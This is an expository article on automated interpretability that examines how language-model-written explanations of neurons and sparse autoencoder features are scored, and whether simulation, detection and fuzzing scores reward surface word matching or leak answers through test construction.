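# Do automated scores for feature explanations reward surface word matching?

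## How feature explanations are written and scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what the internal parts of another respond to. A typical description is short, such as "legal terms and court case references". Another model then uses the description to predict when the part will be active, and the accuracy of its predictions becomes the description's score. Researchers began working this way in 2023, and they now use the scores to compare techniques for breaking models into parts. A high score may mean that the description names what the part represents and does, or only that it suggests words that tend to appear where the part is active.

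### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word ("won't" might be split into "won" and "'t"). At each layer, the model computes long lists of numbers for every token, and the last layer predicts the next token. A neuron is one entry in one of those lists. Its value on a token is called its activation, and the neuron "fires" on that token when its activation is above zero.

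Researchers used to work out what a neuron did by hand, reading the texts it fired on and looking for what they had in common. OpenAI argued in 2023 that this would not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Even GPT-2 XL, a small model by then, has 307,200 neurons. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things, so no short description fits them well.

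Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) eased the second difficulty and made the first one worse. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few ingredients out of a long list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. It takes the state $x$ at one token (512 numbers in the smaller of their two main models) and computes

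$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i .$$

Training sets $M$ and $b$, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, each $f_i$ is a fixed direction (a row of $M$), and $c_i$ is the amount of that direction in the sum. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero on any given token. Each entry of $c$ is a feature, and the entry's value is the feature's activation. Neurons count as features too, since the methods below treat both alike.

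Researchers hope that each SAE feature fires on one kind of thing, but there are too many features for people to read the texts that each one fires on. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs that have 131,000 features for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google. That is about 5.5 million features in total.

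### Writing an explanation and simulating the feature

The procedure that later work has copied or modified comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It involves a subject model, which is the one under study (GPT-2 XL), an explainer that writes the description, and a simulator that makes predictions from it. GPT-4 played both of the last two parts. With the details that Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give in their course notes, the steps for one neuron run as follows:

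1. Run the subject model over 50,000 texts, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the 20 texts with the highest activations.
2. Show the explainer texts from that top group, with the activation beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the simulator the explanation and a set of test texts without the activations, and have it predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
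4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the same method to SAE features, using 64-token fragments. They showed the explainer five of the top 20 fragments and scored the explanation on another five top fragments and five random ones.

Step 3 saves compute by using one prompt for a whole text. The prompt lists every token of the text with the word "unknown" where its activation would stand. At each "unknown", the program reads the probability the simulator gives to each whole number from 0 to 10, and takes the probability-weighted average as the prediction. For example, if the simulator gives probability 0.1 to 0, 0.7 to 1 and 0.2 to 2, the prediction is 1.1.

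The correlation in step 4 is Pearson's. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $p_t$ for the predicted one, and bars for averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(p_t-\bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t-\bar{p})^2}} .$$

The sums run over the pooled tokens of all the test texts, as Chen (2026) describes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, based on OpenAI's released code. A score of 1 means that predictions and activations lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. A simulator that predicts exactly double the true value on every token still scores 1, because the score doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

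In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test text is "We won't stop at the stop sign". The activations below and the predictions from two rival explanations are made up.

| | We | won | 't | stop | at | the | stop | sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
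| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after a negation" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the first explanation, the averages are 1 and 2.25, the numerator is 54, and the sums of squares are 56 and 121.5, so $r = 54/\sqrt{56 \times 121.5} \approx 0.65$. The second explanation scores 0.98. If the sentence were instead "We won't stop at the red light", the word "stop" would occur only once, the first explanation would no longer make a mistake, and its score would rise to 1. An explanation that is too broad loses points only if the test texts contain the word in a context where the feature doesn't activate.

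This problem has been known since the method was introduced. In their paper, Bills and colleagues credit their coauthor Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly, and that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. They also report that human judges preferred the explanations that scored well. This is some reassurance that the score tracks what people recognise as a good description, though judges who see the same kind of texts as the simulator can make the same mistakes. OpenAI warned that a high-scoring explanation might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text because it describes a correlation.

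### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive. The single-prompt version needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to tokens inside its prompt, and providers of the best closed models did not give these out. Without them, the simulator has to predict each token's activation separately, which costs several times as much. EleutherAI proposed two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing, and Paulo and colleagues, most of them from EleutherAI, developed both in their 2025 paper.

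Both tests treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. The reasoning is that an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly.

In detection, the scorer model receives an explanation and several short texts, and labels each text 1 if it should activate the feature and 0 if not. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues use includes a worked example with five texts and the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The correct label is 1 for "Getty Images Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss" and 0 for a fragment about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. A text that mentions a defensive end also gets 0, but one about tackles and guards gets 1, so even the example labels leave some doubt about how literally the scorer should take an explanation.

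In fuzzing, certain tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer has to decide whether all of them fit the explanation. With the same football explanation, the Gronkowski text with "tight end" marked is correct. The text about the defensive end, with "defensive" and "to the" marked, is incorrect because "to the" is not a football position. An explanation can therefore do well on detection while being vague about which tokens the feature fires on, provided it picks out the right kind of text, and can do well on fuzzing while being vague about the text, provided it picks out the right kind of token.

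The usual summary of the answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of positives with answer 1} + \text{share of negatives with answer 0}\big).$$

Positives are the items whose correct answer is 1, meaning activating texts in detection and correctly marked texts in fuzzing. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positives and negatives so that a scorer can't get a high score on an uneven test by always giving the more common answer. EleutherAI ran detection with 50 positives and 20 negatives per feature. A scorer that always answers 1 is right on 71% of those items, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. A scorer that accepts 40 of the 50 positives and rejects 18 of the 20 negatives has a balanced accuracy of (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85.

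When a scorer gives a degree of confidence rather than a yes or no, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of positives accepted against the share of negatives accepted as the threshold for a "yes" moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly picked positive gets a higher confidence than a randomly picked negative, with ties counting half. For example, if the positives get 0.9 and 0.6 and the negatives get 0.7 and 0.2, the positive has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is again 0.5. Paulo and colleagues use this measure for two further tests of their own. One is based on the probability a model assigns to a text, and the other on the similarity between embeddings (numerical summaries) of the text and the explanation. They add a separate "intervention"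 score for a feature's effect on the model's output.

The savings were large. These are their estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, at the prices of the time:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
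| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

With Llama, the cheaper form of simulation costs five to six times as much as either new test, and the more expensive form costs about 30 times as much.

Fuzzing and detection, which take less compute than simulation, only partly measure what simulation measures. On 800 explanations of Gemma features, Paulo and colleagues found a Spearman correlation, which compares rank orderings, of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings, at 0.69 over 81 explanations, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

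Their examples of disagreement are more informative than the coefficients. One feature, explained as "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scores 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When the scorer is shown a text with "is" marked, it can recognize that "is" fits the explanation. When it is shown whole texts, it has little basis for telling which ones activate the feature, since ordinary prose is full of such verbs. The explanation gets a high fuzzing score for identifying the right type of word, even though it includes hardly anything about when the feature responds to that word. Another feature, which fires on parts of web addresses that contain query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the wrong marks mostly fall on text outside links, so the scorer easily rejects them. In simulation, the scorer fails because it has to identify which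 parts of the address activate the feature.

### Where the test texts come from

All of these numbers depend on the test texts, especially the negatives. Texts drawn at random from a large corpus would rarely activate a rare feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, around 0.01% of all tokens. The ten fragments that Cunningham and colleagues used per feature contain 640 tokens in total. If all ten were random, they would contain about 0.06 active tokens on average, so most such samples would have no activations to predict.

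The standard compromise for simulation is "top-and-random" scoring, which mixes texts where the feature fires most strongly with random texts. This gives higher scores than random texts alone. When Cunningham and colleagues recomputed their scores using only random fragments, the values were much lower, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. They regard random texts as the better test in principle, given a large enough sample.

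Detection and fuzzing take little enough compute to allow a wider range of positives. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, so that weak activations count as much as strong ones, alongside 100 non-activating texts. In the original version of fuzzing, EleutherAI made negatives by marking the wrong tokens in activating texts. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features and their explanations, instead puts random marks on non-activating texts for its *eleuther_fuzz* score. Two fuzzing scores may therefore come from rather different tests. Chen also showed that the way a program cuts and marks the texts can by itself reveal the answer.

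The negatives in these tests are usually chosen at random, so they seldom resemble the positives. EleutherAI described the consequence in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of text matching the explanation that activates the feature, and recall is the share of text activating the feature that matches the explanation. For the "stop" feature, the explanation "the word 'stop'" has full recall but poor precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has full precision but misses every "won't stop". Testing on many positives reveals low recall. Revealing poor precision requires negatives that contain "stop" without a negation before it, and a random fragment of a few dozen tokens rarely contains "stop" at all. Paulo and colleagues say in an appendix that random negatives cannot show whether a feature fires on a token in a specific context or on that token in general.

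An explanation's score also depends on which texts the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations all concern buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. An explainer that saw only those texts described the concept of a buffer, and its description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When the explainer saw texts from the whole range of activations, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The feature seems to depend considerably on a string of letters, so the second explanation is more accurate and should score higher.

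### Where researchers use the scores

Simulation scores were first used to compare methods. Cunningham and colleagues averaged them over 150 features per method to argue that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, random directions or the components that older statistical methods find. The advantage shrank in the later layers. They also list the first five features of one dictionary with their scores. The two highest-scoring explanations are about the number 5 (0.57) and the letter W (0.55). "Legal terms and court case references" gets 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" gets −0.11. Five features are too few to prove that the scores favour surface forms, but they help explain why people came to suspect it.

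*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) includes an automated interpretability score among its eight measures for SAEs. The score resembles detection, in that GPT-4o-mini reads an explanation and predicts which texts in a shuffled set activate the feature. The set contains top-activating texts, texts sampled in proportion to their activation, and random texts. Users can compare more than 200 SAEs, and the 2025 version covers seven SAE designs. Scores improve with longer training and wider dictionaries, so they are relevant to decisions about how long to train an SAE and how large to make it. Zhang and Wang (2026) ran an explain-and-score pipeline on hundreds of SAEs to check whether each feature stands for a single concept. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) object that this approach makes it hard to separate the quality of the explanations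 from the interpretability of the features, but they agree that most evaluations still begin with a one-sentence explanation and a model that predicts from it.

Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million features and similar directions by the meaning of their explanations, among other ways, so a misleading explanation sends users to the wrong feature. Many of these labels come from Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* method, a modified form of OpenAI's 2023 procedure. The label can depend heavily on which model writes it. For feature 4668 in an early layer of GPT-2 small, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "numbers or quantities", while GPT-4o mini, using the same method, wrote "instances of the word 'scores' associated with various contexts". To test whether the feature responds to the general meaning or the specific word, we would need texts that are full of quantities but never use the word "scores",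 and random sampling would find those only by chance.

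## What "rewarding word matching" can mean

The two labels for feature 4668 can hardly both be right, and a test that gave both a high score would be a poor guide to the feature. Critics who expect such results often say that the scores reward word matching. That complaint combines four different claims about the scorer, the feature, the test texts and the way programs build the test items, and one of these claims isn't a criticism.

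### Four claims

The scorer may compare wording, answering "yes" when the explanation and the text share words, without using the explanation's meaning. One test is to rewrite the explanation so that it keeps its meaning but loses its original words, for example by changing "financial institutions" to "organisations that take deposits and make loans". A sharp drop in the score would confirm the claim, and little change would refute it for that scorer. Of the scores in use, embedding similarity is the closest to direct comparison, though embeddings reflect meaning as well as spelling. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between embedding similarity and human ratings, well below the correlation for detection scores. This suggests that a scorer model does more than measure how similar the explanation is to the text.

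Alternatively, the feature itself may detect particular words, in which case an explanation that says so deserves its high score. EleutherAI devised a direct check for features that fire on only a few different tokens. It puts one of those tokens among 19 others drawn at random from the vocabulary and runs the resulting string through the model. If the feature still fires, it is responding to the token regardless of context; otherwise it needs context, as the "stop" feature needs a negation. A feature that also fires on synonyms is not just detecting one word.

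Sceptics usually have in mind a case where the explanation names a concept, the feature tracks only words that accompany the concept, and the test texts contain either both or neither. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, describe observations that would expose this mismatch. They studied features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which earlier researchers had taken to represent reasoning. By their definition, a genuine reasoning feature must not fire on ordinary text that merely contains words like "therefore", and must keep firing when a paraphrase changes the wording of an argument but not its logic. They tested the first condition by inserting a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into non-reasoning text. This activated 45% to 90% of the candidate features, depending on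 the model, layer and dataset.

These experiments test only the feature. Showing that the score is also at fault requires a conceptual explanation that scores well on ordinary test texts but poorly on texts where the word and the concept occur separately. If the explanation still scores well on those texts, there is no mismatch.

SAE training gives some reason to expect mismatches. Ma and colleagues model the internal state on reasoning text as

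$$h = a v_1 + b g ,$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is random variation from the many ways to phrase the same reasoning. The variation spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and its expected squared length is 1. Suppose the SAE has a feature for every one of these directions, all at right angles. Its penalty on the coefficients, with weight $\lambda$, then shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any that were smaller than that.

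With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 directions of variation, the cue and the variation start out equally large overall. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. The other coefficients have a typical size of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 sets about 95% of them to zero, and only about 1% of the variation's squared length survives. Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving amount shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They offer this as motivation for their experiments, since real training is messier, and they don't treat words and reasoning as competing. The two often occur together, and the penalty favours the part that looks the same every time.

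The last possibility is that a scorer does well without using the explanation's words or meaning. If a program crops every activating text so that the strongest activation falls in the middle, a scorer could do well at fuzzing by checking whether the middle token is marked. To rule this out, Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items, and only if shuffling the explanations among features brings the scorer down to that rule's level or below. Some stored scores don't beat the rule, but this doesn't prove that the scorer used the same cue. Shuffling also can't show whether a scorer relies on words or on meaning, because a shuffled explanation usually gets both wrong.

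### The feature that fires on "bank"

To see how these claims differ, suppose a feature fires on the token "bank" wherever it occurs, and three explainers describe it as "the word 'bank'", "financial institutions" and "text about money". The table shows how a competent scorer would answer in a detection test.

| Test texts | Number | Feature fires | "the word 'bank'" | "financial institutions" | "text about money" |
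|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, with "bank" | 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Random | 10 | no | no | no | no |
| "river bank" | 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| "credit union", without "bank" | 5 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pocket money, no institution | 5 | no | no | no | yes |

With only the finance and random texts, all three explanations have a balanced accuracy of 1. Adding the texts about river banks and credit unions leaves the first explanation at 1 and lowers the other two to 0.67. Once the texts about pocket money are also included, for 35 texts in total, "financial institutions" gets 0.71 and "text about money" gets 0.58.

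The lexical label is correct here, and the conceptual labels got undeserved credit on the easy test. The phrase "the scores reward word matching" could wrongly suggest that labels about words score too high. The perfect score for "financial institutions" also didn't come from comparing wording. A finance text that mentions a bank need not contain "financial" or "institution", so the scorer had to use the meaning of "bank". A scorer with more knowledge would make the same mistake, because the problem is the choice of texts.

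A different feature could fire on mentions of financial institutions under any name. The easy test would give the same three perfect scores, but on the full set "financial institutions" would score 1 and "the word 'bank'" would score 0.71, which changes the ranking. The easy test can't distinguish the two features, so it favours neither words nor concepts.

Simulation would do somewhat better with the original texts. Given the explanation "text about money", a simulator would probably predict activity on "loan" and "deposit", where the "bank" feature is inactive, and this would lower the correlation. "Financial institutions" would usually avoid this penalty, as "the word 'stop'" did in the sentence about the red light.

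### The sceptical argument

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, sorts the published criticism of these scores into three families. Baseline critiques show that random or degenerate systems score about as well as real SAEs. Precision critiques show that tests let over-broad explanations through, and causal critiques show that predicting a feature's activation is different from predicting its effects. The case against word matching combines the last two:

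1. Tests contrast texts that strongly activate the feature with random texts.
2. A few characteristic words nearly settle which texts are which.
3. So any explanation that suggests those words will score well.
4. Even a correct prediction of when the feature fires doesn't show what the feature does in the model.

Each of the four claims can be disputed, but if all are true, a high score doesn't show that the explanation identifies either what the feature represents or its causal role.

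Some tests don't contrast a feature's top-activating texts with random ones. Paulo and colleagues vary the positives. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose negative sentences that resemble the positives, so that a loose explanation is more likely to fail on them. But in the pipeline that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes, the explainer still works from top-activating samples.

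Random negatives seldom catch an explanation that is too broad, as with "stop", and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, work out how seldom. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. OpenAI's test used five random texts per neuron, and if a share $q$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five exposes the mistake is

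$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q .$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random negatives contains it is about 0.5%. With 100 random negatives, the number that Paulo and colleagues use, the chance rises to 9.5%, and even then the mistake will usually affect only one of the 100.

Characteristic words nearly determine the correct answers for the items when those words are rare in ordinary text, but not when they are common, which is why the explanation about linking verbs did so badly on detection. If the feature really is a word detector, the word should determine the answers. This is a problem only when the rival explanations include one about words and one about meaning, as in the "bank" case.

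"Any explanation that suggests those words" is also too strong, because the explanation has to suggest the right words without suggesting many others, and that takes real information about the feature. Chen found with one scorer that a shuffled explanation can fail completely where the real one does well. It is harder to answer a sceptic who claims only that too many different explanations and features pass the same test. Of the 722 hand-labelled SAE features that McCann examined, 101 have the label "plural nouns". They are spread over 18 layers of two models, and the annotators' notes describe some as firing in algebra and others in scientific text or in several languages. The label may be true of all 101, but a researcher could not tell from a high detection score for it which of them they were looking at.

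McCann's remedy is to compare a feature with its closest neighbours. The scorer is given two texts, one on which only the feature fires and one on which only the neighbour fires, and must assign the higher probability to the first. A label that fits both texts equally well scores about 0.5, however well it scores against random text. McCann has not run this test on machine-written explanations.

The best reply to the objection about causal role is that OpenAI never offered the score as a measure of it. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their method explains a neuron only as a function of the input text. In their example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be causing the model to capitalise the next word, or it might be counting sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases. This reply answers the charge that OpenAI misrepresented the score,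 but it concedes that the score doesn't measure causal role.

A bolder reply is that activation patterns carry some information about effects. Huang and colleagues found that neurons whose activations closely track the tokens for a concept had far larger effects on related tasks than random neurons, though neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations mostly did not. Other features have a clear effect but no clear activation pattern. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts it fires on have no simple description, and its explanation scores only 0.6 on detection. Harder test texts would not help in either case, because an explanation could predict activation perfectly on every text and still not establish the feature's effects.

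### Precedents

Researchers found a similar problem in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For two large datasets, crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit requested labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise. It got 67% right on one dataset and about 53% on the other, while always giving the most common answer gets about 35% on either. The workers' wording contained clues to the label, which the paper calls annotation artifacts. For example, workers often wrote contradictions by adding "no" or "nobody". The word "cat" also pointed to a contradiction, probably because many premises described photographs of dogs.

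Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that a model given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten datasets, and argued that future datasets should report such a result. Chen's demand for explanation-free rules is the same proposal, except that it withholds the explanation instead of the premise. Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the answer. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on hypotheses from one model does much better on hypotheses from other models than on human ones, which suggests that the models share habits. This is a concern when a language model writes the test texts for explanations.

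Gururangan and colleagues split the test items by whether their premise-blind classifier had labelled them correctly. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore overstated its ability, but it had learned more than the clues. The researchers also warn against simply deleting the easy items. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a clue to the other two answers. Hard negatives for explanations could cause the same problem. If every text containing "river" is a negative, the word alone is enough to identify those texts as negatives.

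A closer precedent is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which examined the sentences that most activate individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to the meanings of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described events, and in novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The collections occupy separate regions of BERT's internal space, so the strongest activations in each come from different kinds of sentence.

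An explanation written from the Quora sentences could score very well on other Quora sentences while describing little beyond Quora. Even a clear pattern among a neuron's top-activating sentences was weak evidence that the BERT neuron was dedicated to a particular concept. Both annotators saw a pattern for 80% of the neurons, but also for 82% of randomly chosen directions.

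## Whether the scorer reads the explanation, and whether it reads meaning or wording

One way to check a feature score is to hide the explanation, as Gururangan and colleagues hid the premise from their classifier. If a simple rule passes the test without the explanation, a high score is poor evidence that the explanation is right. If the rule fails and a language model given the explanation passes, the model must be using the explanation. Rewording it can then help show whether the model relies on its exact words.

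### Fuzzing without the explanation

Chen ran this check on the fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The sample covers 500 random features and 1,001 scoring runs, almost all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 25 short texts, 20 that activate the feature and five that don't. Each wrong answer on one of those five lowers the balanced accuracy by 0.1.

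The problem comes from how the program builds these items. It cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, and in 91.3% of these texts the peak falls on the ninth token. It marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in that text, which almost always includes the ninth. In the non-activating texts it marks random positions, but it restarts the random number generator from the same seed for each text. It therefore marks the same positions in every non-activating text for a feature, and these almost never include the ninth.

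A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which were given the explanation, averaged 0.838 on the same runs (0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama).

The number of marks also reveals whether a text activates the feature. Chen found an average of 3.6 marks on non-activating texts and 1.9 on activating ones, although according to Neuronpedia the non-activating texts have random tokens highlighted "with the same proportion" as the activating ones. The program sets the number for non-activating texts by counting every active token in the activating texts, including weakly active tokens that it doesn't mark there. A rule that answers "no" when a text has exactly the number of marks set for non-activating texts, and "yes" otherwise, scores 0.969.

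Rules of this kind have a ceiling, which depends on how differently the program marks positives and negatives. Suppose a rule uses only the marks, and answers "yes" to a share $q_+$ of the positives and a share $q_-$ of the negatives. Then

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\,(1 + q_+ - q_-) \;\le\; \tfrac12\,(1 + \mathrm{TV}), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_M \big|p_+(M) - p_-(M)\big| ,$$

where $p_+(M)$ and $p_-(M)$ are the shares of positives and negatives with the pattern of marks $M$. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two sets have the same mix of patterns and 1 when they have none in common. The best possible rule answers "yes" to every pattern that is more common among the positives, and it reaches the ceiling.

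The count rule is a simple case in which $M$ is the number of marks. Every negative in a run has the same number of marks. If 6% of the positives also have that number, TV is 0.94 and the ceiling is 0.97, very close to the 0.969 that Chen measured. If positives and negatives had the same mix of patterns, any rule based on the marks would score 0.5.

The centre-token result is less secure than the count result because the centre rule, unlike the count rule, depends on the random seed. Neuronpedia stores the texts, the activations and the scorers' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the program picked fresh random positions for each negative, the centre rule would average 0.880 and would not clearly beat the stored scorer, winning on only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

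Other pipelines have different cues. Neuronpedia's newer runs on a Gemma SAE use 127-token texts in which the peak can fall anywhere, and there the centre rule's score falls to 0.552. The count rule still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the stored scorers, although on only 27 runs covering 12 features. The current version of delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released, no longer centres its texts by default. Its negatives always have a mark on the 25th of their 32 tokens, but only 4.3% of positives do, so answering "yes" whenever that token is unmarked scores 0.978. Chen also noticed that for every feature, 10 of delphi's 50 activating test texts had already been shown to the explainer. SAEBench's test, like detection, shows the scorer unmarked texts, so rules about marks don't apply to it.

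### Simulation scores between and within texts

In simulation, no tokens are marked in the text, but a token's position can still help predict its activation. On Neuronpedia's 17-token texts, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.732. If features fired only on the centre token of each activating text, and always equally strongly, the figure would be 0.89. The actual figure is lower mainly because features often fire on neighbouring tokens too. Chen ran two real simulators on 49 of these features, and both did worse than the centre rule, which scored 0.720. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386, and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, scored 0.478.

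OpenAI's original test doesn't centre its texts, but it mixes top-activating texts with random ones. Chen took 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's public release, where the five top-activating texts for each neuron come first in the file. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 everywhere else has an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's published predictions average 0.160, and the rule scores higher on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the file, so it can't have used this rule. But the result shows that predictions can score this high on the simulation test without any information about individual tokens.

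The reason is that the correlation pools the tokens of all the texts. A simulator can therefore raise its score by predicting higher values throughout the right texts, as well as by picking out the right tokens inside each text. Suppose one text of four tokens has activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and another has four zeros. A simulator that predicts 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second singles out no token within either text, but its predictions have a correlation of 0.38 with the real activations.

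The two contributions separate exactly, as Chen shows. Subtract from every activation the average for its text, and do the same with the predictions. Let $r_w$ be the correlation between what is left of the two, and let $r_b$ be the correlation between the texts' average activations and average predictions, weighted by length. Then

$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} .$$

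Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in the real activations that comes from differences between the texts' averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. The formula holds because the remainders in each text sum to zero, so their products with the text averages cancel.

If a prediction is constant within each text, it has no remainders, so $\hat\eta = 1$ and the term with $r_w$ disappears. Its score is then $r_b\,\eta$, which cannot exceed $\eta$. In the example, the squared deviations from the overall average sum to 56, and the difference between the texts' averages of 2 and 0 accounts for 8 of that. So $\eta = \sqrt{8/56} \approx 0.38$, and the rule's score equals this maximum.

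For the 400 neurons, $\eta$ averages 0.288. Someone who knew only each text's true average activation, and not which tokens were active, could therefore score well above GPT-4's simulator. With GPT-4's explanations, the simulator Jev scored 0.197 on these neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4, but 0.027 of that lead came from differences between texts and only 0.010 from the choice of tokens within them. When Chen used rank correlation instead, Jev had no lead (0.074 against GPT-4's 0.083).

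An explanation such as "text about money" can score well on the between-text part by picking out the right texts, even if it's vague about which words in them matter. To score well on the within-text part, an explanation has to pick out the right tokens. Neither part separates a concept from its usual words, because an explanation that suggests the word "bank" helps to find both the right texts and the right tokens.

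### Giving the scorer the wrong explanation

Even if a rule beats a language model, the model may still have used the explanation. Shuffling the explanations among features tests directly whether it did. EleutherAI, in 2024, and Paulo and colleagues both included scores for random explanations as a comparison. This control differs from a random-model baseline, which keeps the pipeline but randomises the model under study.

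Chen combined the control with texts that lack the position cue. For 49 of the GPT-2 features, the new test has ten 64-token windows (eight for one feature) from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Up to five contain an activation, at a position that Chen chose at random, and five are random text. The average correlations were:

| Source of the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
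| Jev, correct explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from the real activations | 0.171 |
| Each text's real average activation | 0.166 |

Both models clearly use the explanation. Jev did better with the correct explanation on 46 of the 49 features, and Llama did on 41. Most of Jev's score (0.285) comes from choosing the right tokens within a text. The baselines in the last two rows are very hard to beat because they use the real activations that the simulators are meant to predict, but Jev still beats both. Llama doesn't clearly beat the position chosen separately for each feature.

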